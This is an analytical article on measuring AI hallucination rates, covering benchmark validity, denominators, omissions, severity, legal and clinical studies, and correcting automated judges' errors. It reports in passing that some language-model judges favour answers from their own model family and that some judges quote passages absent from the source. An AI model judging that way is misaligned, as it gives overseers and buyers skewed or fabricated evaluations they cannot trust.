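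Two tests can also rank models alike because they share a scoring format rather than a concept. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and examined which of these explained agreement among the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they separated tests graded by a language model from all others, sharing a format strongly predicted agreement (a coefficient of 0.526) and sharing a concept did not (−0.058). None of these was a hallucination test, but the same could well happen with two hallucination tests that both use automated judges.

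Flaws in a test may barely change how it ranks models. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examines superficial cues in TruthfulQA that can give away the right answer. Removing the affected questions left 476 of 790, and the resulting ranking of 14 models still had a correlation of 0.915 with the original. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned test. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to rank models, but it doesn't show that the original scores measured truthfulness alone.

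*BenchBrowser* (2026) found that sets of questions relevant to the same use could rank models quite differently, sometimes in reverse order. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that results on hallucination tests, including TruthfulQA and the medical test Med-HALT, depend heavily on how the prompt is worded, even when the questions are the same.

### Hallucination or general knowledge

A hallucination score should also differ from measures of other properties. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why with mathematics. If scores on one maths test track scores on a history quiz as closely as they track another maths test, nobody has evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. The standard model for examining this is

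x = Lf + e

where x is the list of a model's test scores, f its underlying capabilities, L a table of how strongly each score depends on each capability, and e the error. Two good hallucination tests should both depend strongly on the same capability, and a history quiz should depend on it less.

In practice, a single general factor tends to account for most of the variation in scores. In one study that Kearns reviews, it accounted for about two-thirds of the variation among 591 models. Kearns argues that such factors are often proxies for model size. His alternative statistical model assumes that size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, and it allows for measurement error. It fit the scores on a large public leaderboard better than the standard one did, and it predicted results on unseen tests better than methods based on size.

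Hallucination tests seem exposed to this problem. Desai and colleagues, following an earlier classification, class TruthfulQA as a "knowledge" test, and they found that knowledge tests correlate with reasoning tests about as strongly as with one another. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared 14 models on two tasks, writing accurate descriptions in Chinese and locating hallucinated passages in a given text. Scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.832, and the paper suggests that both tasks may draw mainly on facts the model has memorised.

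A hallucination score should correlate somewhat with knowledge, since a model with more knowledge is less likely to say something false. The problem arises if the score measures little else. For example, a bank's assistant has to follow a fee schedule that it could not have memorised, and a test of memorised facts is weak evidence that it will do so.

### Prediction of errors in use

The most valuable evidence would show that systems with better scores later make fewer errors in real use. Freiesleben gives the example of someone choosing a model to fill in tax forms based on its reasoning score, who should first check whether that score correlates with success at filling in tax forms.

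*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) comes close to such a check. It compared 160 benchmark measures with human ratings in 55 categories and found that the two agreed well on average. But ratings for open question answering, the category closest to what a customer assistant does, were uncorrelated with most of the benchmarks. Both results are tentative because each correlation rests on only four average scores. The ratings also measure quality rather than the number of errors.

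Published comparisons between hallucination scores and errors later seen in live use are hard to find. A supplier could make one without much difficulty, using the hallucination rates from testing its last ten versions and, for each version, a random sample of live answers checked by people.

Even that would leave out how an error affects the person who reads it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) observes that technical research has become more precise about how often hallucinations occur but has largely neglected how users interpret them. A credit officer who compares every figure with the application will catch a mistake that a hurried colleague lets through.

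### Bench-2-CoP

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, lists properties that developers of the most powerful models should consider when they assess large-scale risks. The list includes capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do), and "tendency to hallucinate" is one of the propensities. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much of the list existing tests cover.

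Researchers collected 194,955 questions from six tests: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, BIG-Bench Hard, and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions written by experts). They labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, then tested how well three language models could reproduce those labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest, with an agreement beyond chance of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers then used it to label the whole collection, allowing several labels per question.

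On average, 61.6% of the questions in a test received the label "tendency to hallucinate", 31.2% "lack of performance reliability" and 17.2% "discriminatory bias". No question concerned evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automated AI research, the capabilities central to scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot provide the evidence the Code requires.

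The study's own tables don't support reading the 61.6% as evidence that developers test hallucination thoroughly. The figure is a simple average of six benchmarks' shares, which range from 7% for BBQ to 93% for TruthfulQA. The abstract describes it as a share of "regulatory-relevant questions", but it matches the counts only as a share of all questions. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, supplies 83% of the hallucination labels. The labelling treats a wrong answer as a hallucination, which, as Prandi and colleagues concede, confuses not knowing something with making something up. TruthfulQA, the only one of the six written to elicit falsehoods, supplies 738 of the more than 100,000 labels.

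Some of the labels also look doubtful. In Humanity's Last Exam, 1,852 of the 2,500 questions are labelled for hallucination, and the same number are labelled for a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It is hard to see why three-quarters of an academic exam would test for harmful behaviour, and the identical counts suggest that the judge attached the two labels together. The hand-labelled sample included only 30 questions from this exam, so good overall agreement could easily hide the problem. The total number of hallucination labels also differs between tables, with 104,640 in one and 106,680 in another.

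The finding of zero coverage is more reliable, because a judge would have to miss many relevant questions to overlook a whole category, and exam questions are unlikely to test whether a model evades oversight. But it applies only to six public tests. Prandi and colleagues chose all of them except Humanity's Last Exam from developers' published documents, and they acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

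The study's labels show how a test can end up under the wrong heading in a compliance file. A developer could submit its model's MMLU score as evidence about "tendency to hallucinate" and cite the study in support, even though the score provides almost no evidence of whether the model invents facts when it writes freely.

### Narrow scores for narrow claims

Most of these objections concern broad interpretations of a score, and a supplier can answer many of them by making a narrower claim. For example, the review *Measuring what Matters* considers GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid for measuring performance on school maths, and sees a problem only when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) recommends hallucination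 tests that are specific to one field and draw on its experts' knowledge.

The bank's supplier could state that it drew 1,000 questions at random from last quarter's customer chats, and that bank staff found that 1.5% of the assistant's answers contradicted the fee schedule. Readers can understand this claim without a theory of hallucination, and an auditor can repeat the check. Because the sample is random, they can also reasonably extend the result to the rest of that quarter's chats, and to later ones as long as the assistant and its customers stay much the same.

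Regulators should prefer narrow claims like this, although each one covers less of what a rule protects. The supplier still has to argue that contradictions of the fee schedule are the errors that matter. The assistant can also harm a customer by leaving out a deadline, and the 1.5% does not include omissions. But an official who reads the narrow claim can see that it doesn't cover omissions and ask about them.

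## How one system can have several hallucination rates

On Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* of August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, running at high effort, had a hallucination rate of 1.4%. Three months later the same model had a rate of more than 78% on a new test from a benchmarking firm, announced in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). (The announcement puts GPT-5's rate at over three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, for which it gives 28% in one place and 26% in another.)

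Both firms' figures could be correct, because they measured different things. Vectara asked for summaries of short news articles and counted those its software found unfaithful to the article. Artificial Analysis asked hard factual questions without giving the model a document to consult. Of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, the firm measured the share it answered wrongly rather than declining to answer. A supplier whose product runs on GPT-5 could put either number in a compliance file and call it the hallucination rate.

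### What the wrong answers are divided by

Artificial Analysis publishes enough about its test to let anyone recalculate the rate with a different denominator. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model goes through them once. It can answer or decline. Accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right. The net score, from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. The hallucination rate is

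incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

so a model's correct answers do not enter into it at all.

Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, the highest on both measures. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered 12% of the questions incorrectly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. The table shows these results as numbers of questions and compares them with those of a hypothetical small model that answers few questions correctly and rarely guesses.

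| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented small model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,370 | 150 |
| Wrong | 360 | 228 |
| Declined | 270 | 2,622 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 13% | 60% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 57% | 8% |

The figures for Fable are approximate because Artificial Analysis rounds what it publishes. With rounding alone, the 57% could be anything from about 51% to 63%. If some of the 270 were partial answers, the 13% would be slightly too high, but the true figure could not be below 12%.

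On the benchmark's own rate, the small model looks about seven times better than Fable, but anyone who relied on its answers would be wrong more often than right. Real models behave somewhat like this. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, has a rate of 8% on v1.1, behind only two versions of Google's Gemini 4 at 4%. On the previous version of the test, reported in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model of about a billion parameters. A very small model can't store many facts, so it answers few questions correctly. If it declines almost all the rest, its rate is close to zero.

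Each denominator suits a different question. Suppose a bank's assistant hands a customer over to staff whenever it declines to answer. A manager who wants to know how many customers will be misinformed needs the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. A customer reading one of its answers cares about the share of attempted questions that it answers wrongly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its rate as the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer. A regulator might well ask for that rate for a system that people consult without supervision.

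That description makes a small assumption, since the test shows only that a model answered incorrectly, and a model may misread a question about something it knows. A bigger limitation is that the rate doesn't measure how often the situation arises. Fable fails to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, and the invented model to 95%. Multiplying each model's rate by that percentage gives the share of all questions it answers incorrectly, which is 12% for Fable and 8% for the invented model.

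The benchmark's rate can also rise when a model gets better. If Fable learned the answers to 100 questions that it now declines, it would still give 360 wrong answers, but out of 530 questions instead of 630, so its rate would rise from 57% to 68%. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice as much weight as this rate in its overall index of model ability, but a supplier who quotes only the rate loses that safeguard. The simplest remedy is to state how many answers were right, wrong, partial and declined, so that readers can work out all three percentages.

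### Sentences and whole notes

In medicine, the best-known low hallucination rate comes from software that turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly to compare different instructions to GPT-4. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support.

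A doctor signs a note, not a sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that the note contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%.

The true share of notes with a hallucination is probably lower, because this estimate assumes that errors are independent and the published counts show that they clustered to some extent. In one experiment, the model broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those. The 25 notes it produced were an eighteenth of all the notes but contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. The last of four experiments with a structured output format produced 3. If the notes in both experiments were of average length, the rates per sentence were about 7.5% and 0.4%.

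So 1.47% is an average that includes both versions that might be sold and versions that nobody would sell. In one of the 18 experiments, doctors wrote the notes themselves, and in another the model had to repair notes that already contained errors. The total of 450 is 18 times 25, so it appears to include both of these experiments. The study's purpose was to compare the versions, and the pooled figure is a by-product, but it is the one in the abstract and the one a supplier is likely to quote. A buyer in 2026 can use the study's method but should be wary of the figure, which also describes a 2023 version of GPT-4 and comes from researchers who all worked for Tortus AI, whose own note-writing product supplied the starting instructions.

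### Errors that leave no trace in the output

A hallucination rate does not include omissions, because testers usually check only what the system wrote. To find omissions, someone has to go through the source and decide what the output should have included. Doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues checked 49,590 transcript sentences and found 1,712 (3.45%) that were clinically relevant but missing from the note. Per note, there were 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinated sentences, a ratio of nine to one. The ratio looks closer to two to one in the abstract, which gives the 3.45% right after the 1.47% hallucination rate. The first is a percentage of transcript sentences and the second of note sentences, and a transcript is nearly four times as long as a note. The 3.45% is also low partly because consultations contain greetings, small talk and repetition that no note should include. The omission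 rate would be higher as a share of the clinically relevant sentences.

A regulator who looked only at hallucinations would miss a large drop in omissions between the first and last experiments with the structured format. Over the same 25 consultations, hallucinations went from 4 to 3, a difference that could easily be chance, while omissions that could affect a patient's care fell from 61 to none.

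Summaries are meant to leave things out, so not every omission is a fault. Asgari and colleagues point out that how much to leave out depends on the context and on who will read the note. A specialist who receives a referral needs different details than the patient's own doctor. This makes omissions harder to count than hallucinations, which is probably a large part of why most tests don't count them. Some newer tests do check for completeness. In one that Artificial Analysis runs, on questions about long medical records, an answer passes only if at least two of three automated judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record.

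### Severity

A wrong date and a wrong dose also count equally in a rate. Asgari and colleagues called an error "major" if it could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 (44%) were major, compared with 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17%). They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is right for a single error picked at random. But the totals matter more for a hospital, and there were more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

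Dividing by sentences hides this again. Major hallucinations were 0.65% of note sentences and major omissions 0.58% of transcript sentences, so the hallucinations look slightly more frequent.

Severity grades can make a comparison misleading. The abstract reports that better instructions brought "major errors below previously reported human note-taking rates". The human figures, from an earlier study, are 1 error and 4 omissions per note, apparently of any severity. One of the two best versions left out 10 major and 74 minor items in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which is slightly fewer than the human figure. Counting only the major omissions gives 0.4 per note, which makes the model look ten times better than a person. In the study's one experiment with notes written by doctors, the doctors produced slightly more hallucinations than the model and fewer omissions.

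The paper then grades major errors further by combining each error's likelihood with the harm it would do, as makers of medical devices do. The harm scale runs from minor to catastrophic and accounts for the number of patients. "Major" has a different meaning on this scale, where one patient's death, for example, would be "major" and several deaths would be "catastrophic". Someone who applied that meaning to "84 major hallucinations" would be needlessly alarmed.

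Grading of this kind is still unusual for generated text. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) write that structured methods for assessing the risk to patients from clinical summaries remain limited. They adapt failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product can fail and rank them by severity and likelihood. This produces a list of priorities, which gives a hospital more information than a single percentage but is harder to fit on a form.

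### What counts as a hallucination: the legal research tools

In 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale tested AI tools that two large legal publishers sold to lawyers. The tools search a database of cases and statutes and write an answer with citations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters told customers that its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Stanford HAI, which announced the results, reported that LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information in more than 17% of cases, and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so in more than 34%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) summarises the published version of the study, in which the figure for Westlaw is 33%. The figure for GPT-4, without a legal database,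 was 43%.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as an answer that is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source for something the source does not support. Suppose a tool correctly says that a claim expires after three years, but cites a real case about something else. The answer is a hallucination under this definition, but it would pass a test of factuality alone or a test that only checks whether the cited case exists.

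Suppose a tool gives 200 answers, of which 20 contain a false statement of law and another 14 are true but cite a source that doesn't support them. Every cited case is real. The hallucination rate is 17% under the two-part definition, which counts both kinds of error, and 10% if only false statements count. If only invented cases count, the rate is zero and the tool could be described as "hallucination-free".

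LexisNexis replied that it had promised real, linked citations, not perfect answers. Thomson Reuters instead objected to the test, saying that its own testing of the Westlaw tool, based on how customers use it, had found about 90% accuracy. Some of the Stanford questions contained a false premise. Such questions are good at exposing weaknesses but may be less common in a law firm.

LexisNexis could defend its wording, but most lawyers who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement would hardly think it meant only that the citations exist. An invented case is easy to catch because it isn't in the database. A real case that the tool describes wrongly takes much longer to notice, so the two-part definition is closer to what a court or a client needs to know. Thomson Reuters's objection to the mix of questions was stronger.

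The study also shows that a hallucination rate depends on which answers are counted. Across all answers, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had almost the same rate. But Magesh and colleagues classed more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers as incomplete, because it declined to answer or gave no supporting source, compared with about 18% for Lexis+ AI. If incomplete answers are excluded, the rate is roughly one in five for Lexis+ AI and more than two in five for Ask Practical Law AI.

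These rates are from 2024. LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West &amp; Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading them with caution, because the study seems to have tested older versions of the products. Even at the time, a model also called GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, rather than 43%, in an earlier Stanford study that asked about particular court cases. On Vectara's August 2025 list, GPT-4's rate was 1.8%.

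Later legal tests don't necessarily produce a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis runs one with the legal software company Harvey, in which an AI agent completes 120 pieces of legal work, such as memos. Each result is checked against a list of requirements and against the source documents. Since version 1.1, even work that meets every requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. The list accounts for omissions and the word "material" accounts for severity, but somebody still has to decide what is material. A firm's score on this test can't be compared with the 17% or the 33%.

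### Changing the questions

The choice of test can affect a hallucination rate more than the choice of model. OpenAI reported hallucination rates for seven of its models, without web access, on three tests of long factual answers. The rates ran from 0.8% to 5.9% on a test that asks the models to explain concepts and from 3.7% to 37.7% on *FActScore*, which asks for biographies, so the worst rate on the first test was not far from the best on *FActScore*.

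Vectara changed its test in late 2025. The old leaderboard used 831 short documents, mostly news articles. By then many models had rates so low that they bunched together at the top, and the press was reporting differences that meant very little. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gave the improvement as 0.09%, from 1.49% to 1.4%, which is less than one summary on a test of this size.

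The new collection has 7,731 articles, about half of them difficult, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The results changed a great deal:

| Model | August 2025 | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort) | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

The new test also changed the ranking, which buyers could still have used if all the rates had risen uniformly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, went from behind GPT-5 to first place. A bank that had chosen GPT-5 over Flash-Lite for its low rate on news articles would have made the opposite choice using the new test, even if neither model had changed.

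The new articles may not account for all of this. Vectara also rewrote the instructions, which now forbid inference and limit the summary's length. It doesn't say which effort setting it used for GPT-5, which matters because GPT-5 at minimal effort had a rate of 4.9% on the old articles. Still, Vectara found that rates were consistently higher on difficult articles and generally rose with length, so the articles clearly affect the rates.

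The old leaderboard's ranking did not carry over even to longer documents on the same task, which makes it hard to believe Vectara's earlier description of the leaderboard as a good analogue for how truthful models are overall. But the old test may be the better guide for an assistant that answers from a one-page fee schedule.

Artificial Analysis revised its questions in October 2026, removing "saturated" ones, which most models now got right, and reducing the total from 6,000 to 3,000. It warns that most models have a lower net score on the revised version, v1.1, because the questions changed, not because the models got worse.

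Such a change does not affect every figure in the same way. Suppose a model gets 4,000 of 6,000 questions right, gets 1,500 wrong and declines 500. Removing 3,000 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 67% to 33% and its net score from 42 to −17. Wrong answers rise from 25% to 50% of all questions. But the benchmark's hallucination rate stays at 75%, because it is the share of wrong answers among the 2,000 questions the model did not get right, and none of those were removed. In practice, a given model will have got some of the removed questions wrong, so its rate will change a little.

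A different set of questions from the same pool need not change the result. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the net scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.991 and differed on average by only 0.2 points. But an official could be misled by a change of pool that the file doesn't mention. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 on the old questions, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. Fable 5.2's rate of 57% comes from the new questions. A supplier that upgraded from one to the other could report a fall of 16 points, but someone would have to run both models on the same questions to find out how much of that fall came from the model.

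## Errors made by automated judges, and how to correct for them

Most of the rates described so far are based on labels assigned by a program. If that program wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, even a flawless assistant will seem to hallucinate about 5% of the time. If it misses half of the real errors, the reported rate may be half what it should be. A supplier can have people grade some of the same answers to measure both kinds of mistake, then correct the rate, although the correction also has limits.

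### How a judge arrives at a wrong label

Some errors occur when the judge splits an answer into claims and leaves out context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about John Smith's view of government regulations, taken from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles. If the claim omits the podcast, a fact-checking program may find that he opposes regulations in healthcare and mark the claim false, although nothing contradicts the original sentence.

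Splitting too little can have the opposite effect. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that a judge tended to accept a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it. If "the first replacement is free and arrives in three days" is not split, the judge may confirm from the bank's fee schedule that the card is free and accept the wrong delivery time too. *MedScore* (2025), which deals with medical answers, also identifies redundant claims as a problem. In the debit-card answer, two of the three statements were supported. If the splitter repeats a supported one, the score rises from 67% to 75%.

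The judge then needs evidence to check the answer against, but a web search can return a page that is older or newer than the answer. This can cause errors if the facts have changed in between. For example, a judge that finds last year's fees will flag this year's correct fees as wrong.

The instruction to the judge can have an even larger effect. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* tested seven language models as judges on 900 answers, 300 from each of three small models, which a person had also labelled for factual correctness. One instruction asked, in effect, whether the reference answer supported everything in the response. Another told the judge to object only to contradictions and to specific claims that were untrue. The person found hallucinations in 51% of the answers from Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of those answers under the first instruction and 59%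 under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 54% and 52%, so two strong models can apply the same loosely worded instruction very differently.

Much of the gap came from true details that the short reference answers didn't mention. When the researchers removed such details from a set of answers, the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The first instruction may suit an assistant that should state only what is in the fee schedule, but a judge following it measures faithfulness, not factuality. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes the same problem in clinical notes. A judge that treats everything missing from the transcript as a hallucination will flag legitimate medical inference, such as a doctor's use of "hypertension" when the patient gave only blood-pressure readings.

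Some judges also give a written reason for each label, but these reasons can quote passages that are not in the source. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) had three language models classify 55 research papers and quote the sentence behind each decision. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper being classified. An official who relies on such a reason should at least check that the quoted passage exists.

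### Detectors compared with human labels

Researchers compare judges with people using two measures. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it leaves unflagged. Their average is balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a judge that guesses at random.

*FaithBench* (2024) is a collection of summaries by ten language models with human labels. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56% on it, and Vectara's open detector had 51%. These results are weak evidence about ordinary summaries, because the designers chose articles on which detectors had disagreed. Tamber, Bao and colleagues also used RAGTruth, an easier collection, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). GPT-4o reached 85% on RAGTruth with its best prompt. Vectara's open detector, which the company's leaderboard then used, reached 64%,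 even though its developers had used RAGTruth's training set. Several of the researchers who reported these weaknesses worked for Vectara.

FaithJudge improves on these results by showing the judge other summaries of the same article, along with the errors that people marked in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries in FaithBench and passed 176 of 203 correct ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%. These figures exclude 151 of the 750 summaries, which the annotators had classed as questionable or as containing only harmless additions. The method works only for articles that people have already annotated.

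Results from 2026 vary just as much. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. It missed 0.46% of the wrong answers and flagged 8.5% of the right ones as hallucinated, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased. The researchers had discarded 147 answers that the judge labeled hallucinated and then, on a second check, factual, so its agreement on the full sample was probably lower. TruthfulQA is also an old public test, and its answer key may have been in the judge's training data.

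*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests whether high scores for hallucination detectors reflect actual detection. It covers 22 methods, most of which look for signs of hallucination in a model's internal activity, and six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of wording with no access to any model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A detector with a similar score on HaluEval may have learned only how the test's writers phrase wrong answers.

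All 22 methods did poorly on RAGTruth, where the prompt doesn't give the answer away, scoring between 0.43 and 0.57. This doesn't contradict GPT-4o's 85%, because GPT-4o was given the source and the summary as text. The RAGTruth answers also came from older models, so the methods were apparently measuring one model's internal activity while it processed another model's text. Two methods scored much better on the sixth collection, HaluBench, at about 0.91. But an automated judge produced that collection's labels, and both methods had been trained on such labels, so they may partly have learned that judge's tendencies.

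A supplier that describes its detector as "98% accurate" could therefore be quoting a score from a test that a word-matching program passes. A regulator needs the sensitivity and specificity of the judge the supplier used, measured on answers like those the system gives.

### Length, order and family

A judge's mistakes also affect some of the systems it grades more than others. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes an influential 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better. The study also found that judges preferred longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists later work that confirms these biases and identifies others, such as a preference for a certain emotional tone.

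Order matters most when a judge compares two answers side by side, and a tester can run each comparison in both orders. The effect of length depends on the task. One study reviewed in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* found no preference for long answers. In hallucination tests, length may even count against a system, since a longer answer contains more for a judge to flag. Even under the better instruction in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 27% of the correct answers from Mistral-7B, whose answers were longer, and 9% of those from Gemma-2-9B.

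Favouritism within a model family is harder to establish, because a judge may score related models highly when their answers are in fact better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that adjusted for quality and still found a family preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT and Claude judges tended to score their own families higher. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers. This self-preference was small, comparable to a 0.02 difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but suppliers advertise differences of that size. Some older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

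*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) raises a more serious possibility. A GPT-based judge may miss errors in GPT-written clinical text because neither model can recognise them. This would lower the measured hallucination rate even without favouritism, and running the judge again would not reveal the missed errors.

Evidence is mixed on whether using a panel of different judges reduces errors. In the FaithJudge experiments, a majority vote of three models had a balanced accuracy of 80.7%, below the 84% of the best single model. Caban cites a study of AI agents in which a panel of three models agreed with people less well than GPT-4o mini did alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a medical comparison in which panels gave only limited improvement, and even the best judge reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion,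 so good agreement on completeness would not count as evidence that the judge can assess safety.

### The correction for sensitivity and specificity

Let p be the true share of hallucinated answers, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the hallucinated answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − Sp of the correct ones. In total it flags

q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

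Collecting the terms in p gives q = (Se + Sp − 1)p + (1 − Sp), so

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. (They treat a correct answer as the positive result, so their "sensitivity" is specificity here, and the reverse.)

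Suppose that 20 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are hallucinated and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 18 of the 20, but also 49 of the 980 correct answers. The supplier therefore reports 67 hallucinations in 1,000 answers, or 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity recovers the true rate: (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02.

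The next table shows the rate each judge would report for a system whose true rate is 2%. Rows two to four use error counts from the studies above.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.90 | 0.95 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 mini on TruthfulQA | 0.995 | 0.915 | 10.3% |
| FaithJudge on FaithBench | 0.81 | 0.87 | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 on Mistral-7B's answers, better instruction | 0.89 | 0.73 | 28.4% |
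| Invented lenient judge | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.6% |

GPT-5 mini detects nearly every error but still overstates the error rate fivefold. When errors are rare, almost all answers are correct, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false flags than real ones. Specificity therefore matters most at the low rates that appear in compliance files. At higher rates the bias reverses, and the judge in the first row would underestimate the rate for any system that hallucinated in more than a third of its answers.

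By contrast, a very low reported rate can be far too low but only slightly too high. When Vectara's detector gave GPT-5 a rate of 1.4%, it could not have wrongly flagged more than about 1.4% of the summaries, but it could have missed any number of errors. If it caught only half, the true rate could have been as high as 2.8%. A supplier could benefit by choosing the least sensitive detector, which would report the lowest rate, as the lenient judge in the last row shows.

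### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, based on a sample that people have graded. In the first example, the judge flagged 6.7%. If the supplier puts specificity at 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate falls from 2.0% to 0.8%. At 0.96, it rises to 3.1%. A change of 0.01 in specificity, which few readers will check, can therefore decide whether the system meets a 1% limit.

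The approximate variance of the corrected rate, in the terms used here, is

[q(1 − q)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of answers the judge labelled, m₁ the number of hallucinated answers that people graded to estimate sensitivity, and m₀ the number of correct ones they graded to estimate specificity. With n = 10,000, m₁ = 100 and m₀ = 400, the standard error in the example is about 1.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval around 2% reaches from zero to about 4.5%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 400 correct answers. Running the judge on a million more would hardly reduce it.

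If people had instead graded 500 randomly drawn answers without the judge, the standard error would have been about 0.6 points, half as large. Lee and colleagues work out the conditions under which a corrected judge beats human grading alone. The judge has to be good, and it helps most when the true rate is near one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots, met these conditions, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier test. At a true rate of 2%, the example judge falls far short of them.

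The paper's case for correction is still strong wherever a supplier relies on a judge. In its simulations with an imperfect judge, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracy levels. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

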